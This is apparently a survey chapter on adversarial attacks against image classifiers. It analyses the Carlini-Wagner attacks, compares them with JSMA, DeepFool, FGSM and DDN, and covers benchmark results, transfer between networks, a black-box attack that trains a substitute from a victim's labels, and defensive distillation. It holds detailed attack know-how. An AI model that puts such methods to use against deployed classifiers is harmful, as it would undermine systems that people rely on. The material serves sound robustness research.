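Values of $-2$, $0$ and $2$ for $w_i$ give pixel values of 0.018, 0.5 and 0.982. The optimiser can change $w_i$ by any amount and the image stays valid, but pixels near the ends of the range change slowly with $w_i$. The derivative of $x'_i$ with respect to $w_i$ is $2x'_i(1 - x'_i)$, which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only 0.02 at a value of 0.99. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite $w_i$, and MNIST digits consist mostly of such pixels, so Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

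Removing the bounds let Carlini and Wagner use Adam, an optimiser that sets each variable's step size using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam was much faster. After 1,000 steps, it was within 5% of its final result in 92% of cases.

### Seven penalties compared

The logit penalty performed best of seven candidates, each meant to be zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives the target label. Carlini and Wagner tested every combination of penalty and bound method on 1,000 MNIST instances, with 20 trial values of $c$ and 10,000 Adam steps for each value.

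The table gives their results for randomly chosen targets. Here $p_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$, $(u)^+$ means $\max(u, 0)$, and softplus is $\log(1 + e^u)$, a smooth version of $(u)^+$. The mean distances include only successful attacks.

| Penalty | Change of variables: success | Mean distance | Projected descent: success | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 4.11 |
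| $f_2$: $(\max_{i \neq t} p_i - p_t)^+$ | 44% | 3.22 | 74% | 15.06 |
| $f_3$: softplus$(\max_{i \neq t} p_i - p_t) - \log 2$ | 44% | 3.47 | 74% | 15.84 |
| $f_4$: $(0.5 - p_t)^+$ | 55% | 4.03 | 71% | 7.60 |
| $f_5$: a logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 3.47 |
| $f_6$: $(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t)^+$ | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 3.41 |
| $f_7$: softplus$(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t) - \log 2$ | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 3.43 |

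The attack uses $f_6$ with $\kappa$ added. The low mean for $f_2$ with the change of variables is misleading because that attack succeeded only on the easier 44% of instances. For the penalties that always worked, how the bounds were enforced made little difference. Clipped descent was the worst of the three methods (4.11 for $f_6$), and projected descent was slightly better than the change of variables that Carlini and Wagner adopted.

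These distances don't match the paper's final results for the same attack on MNIST, where the average for random targets is 1.76, not 3.47. The two sets of figures would roughly agree if this comparison used squared distances, which the attack minimises.

Two of the formulas cannot be right as printed. The paper gives $f_1$ as $-\text{loss}(x', t) + 1$, which is zero or negative when the loss for the target is at least 1, meaning that the target is unlikely. Minimising it would move the image away from the target. Reversing the sign gives $\text{loss}(x', t) - 1$, which reaches zero at a target probability of one half if the loss uses base-2 logarithms. The paper gives $f_5$ as $-\log(2p_t - 2)$. Since $p_t$ cannot exceed 1, $2p_t - 2$ is never positive, so its logarithm is undefined.

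The obvious repair, $-\log(2p_t)$, reaches zero when $p_t$ is one half, but it is the cross-entropy minus $\log 2$. Subtracting a constant doesn't move the minimum, so this version should have performed like $f_1$, yet $f_5$ did clearly better than $f_1$. Perhaps the version that Carlini and Wagner ran stopped at zero, as $f_6$ does.

### Why probabilities make poor penalties

The three penalties that failed most often, $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$, all depend directly on probabilities. If the target's logit is 15 below the highest logit and the other classes are too far behind to matter, the target's probability is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and its derivative with respect to the target's logit is about the same. When the gap has narrowed to 1, the derivative is about 0.2, more than 600,000 times as large. The logit gap, by contrast, shrinks at a constant rate of 1 as the target's logit increases.

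No single $c$ suits a penalty like that, because a value large enough to start changing the image outweighs the distance term near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner found that the best constant for $f_4$ averaged $10^6$. They also confirmed that logits behave more simply. Along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial example, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

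Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it fits less well. The derivative of $-\log p_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $-(1 - p_t)$, which is close to $-1$ when the target is unlikely, so the gradient is strong at the start. Consistent with this, cross-entropy never failed in their table. Its distances were about 25% larger than those of $f_6$, which is a disadvantage but hardly makes it the worst of the seven, as they call it in the text. Judging by the four-pixel table, a simpler reason for the larger distances may be that cross-entropy has no cut-off.

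In untargeted attacks, cross-entropy produces tiny gradients, the same problem that affected PGD. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that a trained network often gives the correct label a probability very close to 1. The loss then starts very low and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to find one step size that works throughout.

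### Choosing c, restarting and rounding

Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest $c$ that produces the target label. In a deep network, this usually gives an image near the closest one possible, though it is not guaranteed to find the closest. The distance was within 5% of the best result for any $c$ in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. A fixed $c$ would do much worse because the best value varies so much between images. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best values ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000, and networks trained on adversarial examples often needed higher values than ordinary networks.

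Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum, so the attack can start from several points. It draws new starting points at random from the ball of radius $r$ around the original image, where $r$ is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, and runs a fixed number of gradient descent steps from each.

The last step rounds the pixel values to whole grey levels, which can easily undo a perturbation that barely crosses the boundary. In the four-pixel example, the L2 attack ends at $(0.428, 0.536, 0.464, 0.518)$, which rounds to grey levels of 109, 137, 118 and 132. The rounded image has a margin of $-0.007$, so it gets label B, but only by luck. If the first value had been 110, the margin would have been $0.009$ and the label A.

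If rounding makes the image lose the target label, the attack greedily changes one pixel value at a time until the image has that label again. Carlini and Wagner report that this repair never failed and that all their success rates are for images after rounding.

### A different closest image for each distance

The L2 attack doesn't give the closest image by the other two distances. Adding a one-pixel change to the earlier comparison of L2 and L-infinity perturbations gives the best one for each distance on the four-pixel classifier:

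| Perturbation that reaches the boundary | Pixels changed (L0) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-0.1125,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 1 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |
| $(-0.072,\ 0.036,\ -0.036,\ 0.018)$ | 4 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| $(-0.05,\ 0.05,\ -0.05,\ 0.05)$ | 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The first row changes only the pixel with the largest weight, by $0.45/4$. The second row is the L2 attack's perturbation, and the third is FGSM's. Each perturbation is the smallest by one measure but not by the other two. On a real image the differences are much greater, because the change can be spread over thousands of pixels or concentrated in a few. L0 and L-infinity therefore need their own attacks, and gradient descent on the distance itself doesn't work for either.

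### The L0 attack

The number of changed pixels stays the same while their values vary and then jumps when one of them returns exactly to its original value. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no guidance about which pixels to leave alone. Carlini and Wagner instead work by elimination:

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels.
3. If it succeeds, estimate how much each pixel contributed by multiplying its change $\delta_i$ by the derivative of the penalty with respect to that pixel.
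4. Return the pixel that contributed least to its original value, freeze it there, and go back to step 2.
5. When the L2 attack fails, keep the last successful image.

In the four-pixel example, the first run lowers the margin by 0.288 through the first pixel, by 0.072 through each of the next two and by 0.018 through the last. The attack freezes the last pixel and runs again, reaching the boundary at a distance of 0.092. Freezing one of the middle pixels raises the distance to 0.101, and freezing the other raises it to 0.1125. Freezing the first pixel as well would leave no pixels to change, so the attack returns a one-pixel perturbation.

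The multiplication in step 3 matters. Freezing whichever pixel had changed least, without considering its derivative, led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels in the tests. (The paper says to choose the smallest value of the product, but the products of useful pixels are negative. Taken literally, the rule would freeze the most important pixel first, so it must refer to the size of the product.)

The result is a set of pixels from which the attack can't remove another. The attack may miss a smaller set because it never unfreezes a pixel. Each run of the L2 attack starts with a constant $c$ of about $10^{-4}$ and doubles $c$ until the run succeeds. Each run also starts from the previous solution, which saves a lot of time because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little.

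### The L-infinity attack

The L-infinity distance has a gradient at most points, but it is nonzero only for the pixel that has changed most. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term reduces the first change but doesn't affect the second, which the penalty on logits may increase. After a step the changes might be 0.48 and 0.51, and the distance term now acts only on the second. Gradient descent can alternate between the two pixels like this and make little progress.

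Carlini and Wagner replace the distance with a charge on every change that exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{minimise } \; c\, f(x + \delta) + \sum_i \big(|\delta_i| - \tau\big)^+.$$

All large changes now count at the same time. The threshold starts at 1. If a run produces an adversarial example with every change below $\tau$, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and runs again from the solution it has. Otherwise it stops. (The printed formula has $\delta_i$ without the absolute value, which would let a pixel get darker by any amount at no charge.)

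The smallest possible L-infinity perturbation for the four-pixel classifier is 0.05. After 28 reductions the threshold is 0.0523, so a solution is still possible. The next threshold, 0.0471, is too small, so the attack stops with a largest change between 0.05 and 0.0523. Because each reduction lowers the threshold by 10%, the final perturbation can be up to 11% larger than necessary even if every run finds its own minimum.

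### The rival attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared their L-infinity attack with FGSM and its iterated version, iterative gradient sign. For both, they used the smallest $\varepsilon$ that produced the target label. The iterated version took steps of 1/256.

For L2 the rival was DeepFool, an untargeted attack. It treats every logit as a linear function of the pixels, which makes the boundary between the correct class $y$ and any other class $i$ a flat surface at a distance of

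$$\frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_i\|_2}.$$

DeepFool moves the image to the nearest of these surfaces, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. On the four-pixel classifier, it reaches the boundary in one step, at the exact distance of 0.09. On a deep network, the surfaces are only estimates. DeepFool also stops at the first error it finds, without checking for a closer one.

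The competing L0 attack was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and others had published earlier. It adds pixels to the set of changed ones, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack removes them. For every pair of pixels, JSMA calculates how brightening both would change the target's logit ($\alpha$) and the sum of all the other logits ($\beta$). Among the pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, it picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$ and sets both pixels to full brightness. A second form of the attack darkens pixels instead. JSMA then recalculates and picks another pair, until the classifier outputs the target label or the attack has changed too many pixels. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives 112 pixels as the usual limit on MNIST.

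On the four-pixel image, the brightening form would choose the second and fourth pixels and turn both white. This gives label B at an L2 distance of 0.71, but darkening the first pixel by 0.1125 would have been enough. JSMA also counts changes to all competing logits equally. It rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if it also raises the logit of the least likely class by 15, even though that class has no chance of being predicted.

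### What the comparison found

The tests used a network with four convolutional layers for MNIST (99.5% accuracy), a similar one for CIFAR-10 (80%), and Inception v3 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images from each dataset. The table shows the mean distances for randomly chosen targets. The success rate was 100% unless the table gives another figure, and the means exclude failed attacks.

| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
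|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini-Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA, using logits | 56 | 58 | 0% success |
| L0 | JSMA, using probabilities | 45 | 110 | 0% success |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L-infinity | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

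DeepFool is missing from the targeted results because it cannot target a chosen class. A fair comparison uses Carlini-Wagner's easiest target for each image on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and its untargeted attack on ImageNet. DeepFool's mean L2 distance was 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, compared with 1.36, 0.17 and 0.32 for Carlini-Wagner.

The advantage is largest for L0. JSMA's score on ImageNet is zero because Carlini and Wagner counted it as a failure without running it. An Inception image has 268,203 values, so testing all the pairs would take about $2^{36}$ operations per step. Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack changed 410 pixels on average, many more than on MNIST but a smaller share of the image (about 0.5%, compared with 2%). When the target was the least likely class, the average rose to 5,200 pixels.

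JSMA could also be improved. Wiyatno and colleagues removed the fixed target and let the attack choose at each step among all classes and between brightening and darkening pixels. On their MNIST network, this reduced the average number of changed pixels from about 35 to 15. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed only 8.5 for its easiest targets, though on a different network.

The Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack performs only modestly better than iterative gradient sign, so most of its improvement over FGSM comes from taking many steps.

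The paper's abstract describes the new attacks as "often much more effective (and never worse)" than earlier ones, but one entry in its results contradicts this. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign had a mean L-infinity distance of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and both succeeded every time. The difference of 18%, or about a third of a grey level, has no practical importance, and the coarse steps of the threshold could account for much of it. Wiyatno and colleagues repeat the claim of superiority in their survey, writing that the three attacks "consistently outperformed the incumbents" in average distortion and success rate.

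Two other claims in the paper are slightly too strong. Carlini and Wagner say that their L0 and L2 attacks reduce distortion by a factor of 2 to 10, but compared with DeepFool on MNIST the factor is only about 1.6. They also say that they can give an ImageNet photograph any desired label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel. This changes a value by one grey level, or 0.004, which matches the average for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks needed more, with an average of 0.006 (about one and a half levels) for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely class, though changes of that size are also invisible.

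On MNIST, the L0 perturbations were noticeable, while nearly all the L2 images looked the same as the originals. Turning a 7 into a 6 was the hardest case for all three attacks.

### How close the attack comes to the true minimum

These comparisons are all with other attacks, which may also miss the closest adversarial example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed the true minimum distance and measured how far the attack's results were from it. They used Reluplex, a program that takes a ReLU network and a distance and either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. Starting from the Carlini-Wagner result, they repeatedly halved the interval between the largest distance known to be safe and the smallest known to be unsafe, until it was shorter than 0.001.

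The proofs are slow to compute, so the researchers used a very small fully connected network, with fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy on MNIST. They tested ten digits, targeting all nine wrong labels for each. Under the L-infinity distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. The mean distance was 0.042 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.038 for the true minimum, an average improvement of 11.6%. On a second, adversarially trained network, Reluplex finished 81 cases, with the same average improvement.

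On average, the attack therefore came quite close to the true minimum, at least on a small network without convolutions. It might do worse on the unfinished cases. On the first network, the mean Carlini-Wagner distance for all 90 cases was 0.063, so Reluplex mostly finished the ones with nearby adversarial examples. Despite the close average, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found in many individual cases.

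Carlini and colleagues traced these errors to local minima. In the worst cases, gradient descent started in the wrong direction, often for most of the target labels of the same digit. Random restarts helped little. Gradient descent found the true minimum if the researchers first moved the image slightly towards it, but an attacker doesn't know where it is.

### The cost, and the attacks that came later

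Carlini and Wagner estimated that their L2 and L-infinity attacks were 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, except for iterative gradient sign, which was 10 times faster than theirs. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their own sped-up version of JSMA. They did not give exact times because they had made only some of the programs run on many images at once. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, so the running time is unlikely to deter an attacker.

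Running time matters more to someone who wants to test a defence on thousands of images or generate new adversarial examples at every step of training. Rony and colleagues needed over 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the L2 attack, or about two minutes each. Their alternative, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), took less than ten minutes for all 1,000 and, in untargeted attacks, found adversarial examples closer to the original images.

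DDN gets rid of the constant $c$, and with it the need to repeat the whole search for different values. It keeps a current distance $\epsilon$ and at each step does the following:

1. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
2. If the previous image already had a wrong label, reduce $\epsilon$ by a small percentage; otherwise increase it by the same percentage.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length $\epsilon$ and clip the pixels to $[0,1]$.

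DDN shrinks the distance until the image crosses back over the boundary, then keeps the distance near that value. On the four-pixel classifier, this takes about fifty steps when $\epsilon$ starts at 1 and changes by 5% at a time. DDN works well with cross-entropy, the loss that Carlini and Wagner rejected, because it ignores the length of the gradient and never adds the loss to a distance. The case for using logits is therefore strongest for attacks that weigh a penalty against a distance.

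Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea of an adjustable limit to the L0, L1 and L-infinity distances. The resulting attack, FMN, found smaller perturbations than existing attacks for these three distances and roughly matched the best for L2.

New attacks usually look good in the papers that introduce them because their inventors choose the networks and settings. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same rules, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image, then scored every attack by how close it came to these minimums over the whole range of distances. An attack that always matched them would score 100%.

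No version of Carlini-Wagner made the top five for any distance. For L2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD led with 92.9%, averaged over five networks. The best Carlini-Wagner implementation scored 96.0% on the undefended network, close to the leaders' 98.9%. It trailed by more on two of the defended networks, scoring 60.3% against DDN's 88.7% on one with certified robustness and 79.0% against Auto-PGD's 95.8% on one with a defence that obscures gradients. For L-infinity, it was among the five worst attacks, with 62.5%. The L0 ranking did not include it, and a newer attack called σ-zero came first with 98.4%.

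The budget of 2,000 passes put the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage. It allowed about 1,000 optimisation steps, including the search for $c$, while the original comparison of penalties used 200,000. The ranking therefore shows that newer attacks get better results from limited computation, but it does not show what the 2016 attack could find with its full budget.

The choice of library mattered even more than the choice of attack. On the same undefended network, the L2 attack scored 96.0% in one library, 84.8% in another and 65.3% in a third. Cinà and colleagues found that one implementation computes the gradients of the two competing logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step when one would be enough.

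## Perturbations that carry over to other networks

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can compute gradients on a different network and hope that the altered image fools both. If it does, the adversarial example has transferred. The network used to compute the gradients is called the source, and the network the attacker wants to fool is called the victim.

Researchers measure transfer by how often the victim network makes any error, or by how often it gives the same wrong label as the source network. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a 3 until the source labels it 8, and the victim then labels it 5. The attack succeeds if it was untargeted but fails if the attacker needed an 8. The rate for the same wrong label cannot exceed the rate for any error, and it is often far lower.

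Victim networks also misclassify some unaltered images, so *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) counts only images that the victim classified correctly before the alteration.

Two linear classifiers can show how a perturbation carries over. The four-pixel classifier has weights $(4, -2, 2, -1)$ and a margin of 0.45 at $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. A second classifier has weights $(3, -3, 1, 1)$ and a bias of $-0.55$, which also gives a margin of 0.45. FGSM on the first classifier moves the pixels in the directions $(-, +, -, +)$. Each unit of $\varepsilon$ lowers the first margin by 9 and the second by $3 + 3 + 1 - 1 = 6$. At $\varepsilon = 0.06$ only the first classifier changes its label, but at $\varepsilon = 0.08$ both do, even though the change to the fourth pixel raises the second classifier's margin.

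### The 2013 tests

Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of their non-convolutional MNIST classifiers and showed them to all the others. The table gives the error rates for five of the six, on images from the training set:

| Images made for | Average distortion | Linear, decay 0.0001 | Linear, decay 1 | Two layers of 100 | Two layers of 200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
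| Nobody (unaltered) | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Linear, decay 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, decay 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Two layers of 100 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Two layers of 200 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |

The linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the images made for the network with layers of 100 units, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images, so there is no sign of transfer. The same altered images raised the error of the linear classifier with the lightest decay from 6.7% to 28.9%.

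The images that transferred best were also the most distorted. The amount of distortion can't fully explain the transfer, because Gaussian noise more than twice as strong caused only about 5% error in the two-layer networks. Transfer was also uneven between these networks, with an error rate of 20.3% from the larger to the smaller and 6.6% in the other direction.

All of these classifiers had learned from the same 60,000 digits, so they might have shared quirks of that particular sample. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two halves of 30,000. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same architecture, with two layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456. They then altered images from the test set, which none of the networks had seen, and also tried enlarged versions of the perturbations with a standard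 deviation of 0.1. Each cell gives the error rate at the original size (about 0.06) and then at the enlarged size:

| Images made for | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100%, 100% | 26.2%, 98% | 5.9%, 43% |
| B | 6.25%, 96% | 100%, 100% | 5.1%, 22% |
| C | 8.2%, 27% | 8.2%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Nobody (Gaussian noise) | 2.2%, 2.6% | 2.6%, 2.8% | 2.4%, 2.7% |

(The printed formula for the enlargement divides by the Euclidean length of the perturbation. That would shrink it to a standard deviation below 0.004, so Szegedy and colleagues must have meant the root-mean-square size. They also put the increase at 40%, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about 67%.)

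Noise of the same size as the perturbation raised network C's error rate only from 2.1% on unaltered digits to 2.7%, compared with 43% for the perturbation itself. The perturbation's direction, rather than its size, must therefore account for nearly all of the effect, and that direction came from a network that shared no training images with C.

A linear classifier with weights $w$ illustrates how much a perturbation's direction can matter. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ typically changes the margin by about $\sigma\|w\|_2$, while a perturbation of the same length along $w$ changes it by $\sqrt{n}$ times as much, where $n$ is the number of pixels. For MNIST, $\sqrt{784} = 28$. A perturbation computed on another model still has about seven times the effect of noise if the cosine of its angle to the target model's weights is only 0.25.

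At the original size, however, 5.9% is a weak result. L-BFGS images barely cross the source network's decision boundary, so a victim network with a slightly different boundary will usually still classify them correctly. The two halves also came from one collection with the same ten classes, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks trained on different kinds of images.

### Agreement on the wrong label

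Goodfellow and colleagues checked whether classifiers that err on the same image also choose the same wrong label. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network. When softmax regression and the maxout network both erred, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the maxout network both erred, they did so 54.3% of the time. Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would give 11%.

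Across all images that fooled the maxout network, including those that the second classifier got right, the agreement drops to 54.6% for softmax regression and 16.0% for the RBF network. Softmax regression therefore misclassified about 65% of these images (54.6 / 84.6), and the RBF network misclassified about 29%.

Random guessing may be too weak a baseline, though. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a different MNIST classifier with FGSM, it classified more of the images as 4 or 8 as $\varepsilon$ grew. Two classifiers that each split their errors evenly between the same two digits would agree half the time by chance. If something similar happened here, the RBF network's 54.3% would be unremarkable, but 84.6% would still be high. Goodfellow and colleagues took the agreement as support for their theory that networks behave much like linear classifiers, but conceded that the theory leaves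 some of the shared errors unexplained.

### Asking for a more confident mistake

Attackers can make transfer more likely by raising $\kappa$, the logit lead that the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack requires for the wrong class. With $\kappa = 0$ on the first four-pixel classifier, the attack stops at the boundary, at a distance of 0.09. The second classifier's margin falls by 3.8 per unit of distance in that direction, so at 0.09 it is 0.108 and the label is still A. With $\kappa = 0.15$, the attack continues to a distance of 0.12, where the second classifier's margin is $-0.006$ and both classifiers output B.

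The inventors of the attack tried this on two convolutional MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, and varied $\kappa$ from 0 to 40. The transfer rate rose roughly in a straight line and levelled off close to 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. A lead of 20 is enormous on the scale of probabilities, since softmax turns it into odds of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million to one, over the next class. (The same method also worked against a network defended by distillation, though only with a higher $\kappa$.)

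A higher $\kappa$ also means a larger perturbation. The 2013 experiments involved the same trade-off between transfer and perturbation size, but those experiments scaled up an existing perturbation, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a new image. A transfer rate therefore means little unless the perturbation size is reported with it.

### Training a substitute

Transfer removes the need for the victim's weights, but the attacker still has to get a source network from somewhere. Training one normally takes a large labelled dataset. Papernot and colleagues got around this by having the victim do the labelling:

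1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Submit them to the victim and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel value by 0.1. The direction is the sign of the derivative of the substitute's output for the victim's label.
5. Add the new images to the set and repeat from step 2.
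6. After several rounds, run an attack such as FGSM on the substitute and submit the results to the victim.

Step 4 picks images in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, because labels there should help most in copying the victim's boundaries. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

The main test was against MetaMind, an online service that trained an MNIST classifier from uploaded images and returned only labels. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. A substitute that started from 150 MNIST test images was only 81.2% accurate, but MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the FGSM images made with that substitute. A substitute that started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad was 67.0% accurate, and 78.72% of its FGSM images were mislabelled. A substitute can evidently supply useful gradients even when it is a fairly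 inaccurate classifier.

Both attacks used $\varepsilon = 0.3$, or about 77 grey levels, and the transfer rate depends heavily on this size. Against a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves, one substitute's transfer rate rose from 22.35% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to 85.22% at 0.5. The higher figure is not very informative, because a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image grey.

Papernot and colleagues describe the substitute's architecture as having limited impact, but their nine substitutes ranged widely, from 43.48% to 75.74% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The largest drop came from removing all the convolutional layers. An attacker who knows only that the victim classifies images would probably choose a convolutional network anyway.

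The attacker has to know the classes, because the substitute needs one output for each. The starting images should also cover all the classes, because the attacker can't target a class that never appears among the victim's predictions. The attacker also has to know what the victim's ordinary inputs look like. Images of Gaussian noise, clipped to $[0,1]$, would be valid inputs, but when Papernot and colleagues tried noise as queries, the substitutes failed to learn.

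### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and combines information from all of them using a mechanism called attention. Convolutional networks instead slide small filters across the image. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well perturbations carry over from one design to the other. They attacked ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs with a limit of 16 grey levels, and counted any wrong label as a success. VGG-16 and Inception v3 are also convolutional, while ViT and Swin are transformers.

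| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Iteration doubled the success rate on the source network but lowered it on every victim network. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the many small steps exploit details that only ResNet-50 has. The printed photographs showed the same pattern, with single-step perturbations surviving best. Momentum helps because the attack follows a running total of past gradients, which smooths out some of these details. MEF searches for images whose neighbours also have a high loss, and OPS computes gradients while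 applying random transformations and noise.

The basic attacks mostly fail to transfer from a convolutional network to ViT. OPS removes most of the gap, though 16 grey levels is a large limit and people may well notice the change when they compare the images side by side. Attacking several source networks at once also helps. With momentum and four convolutional networks as sources, the success rate was 32.2% on ViT and 65.3% on Swin, more than twice the rates from ResNet-50 alone.

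Transfer also depends on direction. According to *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), every attack tested did significantly worse from Inception v3 to the transformer ViT-B/16 than in the opposite direction. However, attacks can transfer well between transformers. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between transformers and 72.0% to 82.4% between convolutional networks.

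Adversarial examples also transfer well between closely related networks. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found strong transfer from small to large members of the same family, such as from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. They trained 36 architectures on adversarial examples and compared them with ordinary versions. The main experiment used eight networks to generate the examples and sixteen as victims. With perturbations of 16 grey levels, examples from ordinary networks left other ordinary networks with an average accuracy of 32.88%. Examples from adversarially trained networks left ordinary victims with 26.58% and adversarially trained victims with 13.16%.

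Awad and colleagues call it a paradox that defending one network makes it a better source of attacks on others. But their adversarial training used a limit of just 2 grey levels, so the test perturbations were far larger than those the networks had learned to resist. The test shows that these networks are good sources of attacks, but not how networks trained for larger perturbations would perform.

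Transfer fails most often when the attacker wants a particular label. OPS fooled VGG-16 and ViT in over 90% of cases when any error counted, but in the targeted tests by Wang and colleagues it produced the chosen label in 19.7% of cases on VGG-16 and 13.0% on ViT. The best attack in that comparison, L2T, reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports much lower rates for random target labels on three transformers. A standard attack on the target label's logit averaged 0.6% to 2.8%, and a version that attacks many regions of the image at once averaged 1.0% to 7.7%.

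Visible patches can also transfer from one network design to another. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches designed for convolutional networks fooled transformer classifiers at rates from 40.04% to 99.97%, depending on the model. The researchers left the comparison with ordinary patches and random noise to future work. Without a control like the one Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from transfer and how much from covering part of the image.

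## Defences built and broken with these attacks

Keeping a network's weights secret protects it only partly, because adversarial examples transfer between networks. Most defences therefore change the network or its training. In 2016 the most promising defence was defensive distillation, and Carlini and Wagner tested their new attacks on it.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink a network. A large "teacher" network labels the training images with probabilities, and a smaller network trains on those soft labels instead of on single classes. A soft label carries extra information, for instance that a particular 7 looks a little like a 1. Papernot, McDaniel and others turned the idea into a defence by giving both networks the same size and adding a temperature $T$ to the softmax:

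$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}.$$

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at $T = 1$, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at $T = 100$. The defence has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
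3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when classifying new images.

Soft labels were meant to keep the second network from fitting quirks of the training data, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. In the first tests on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$.

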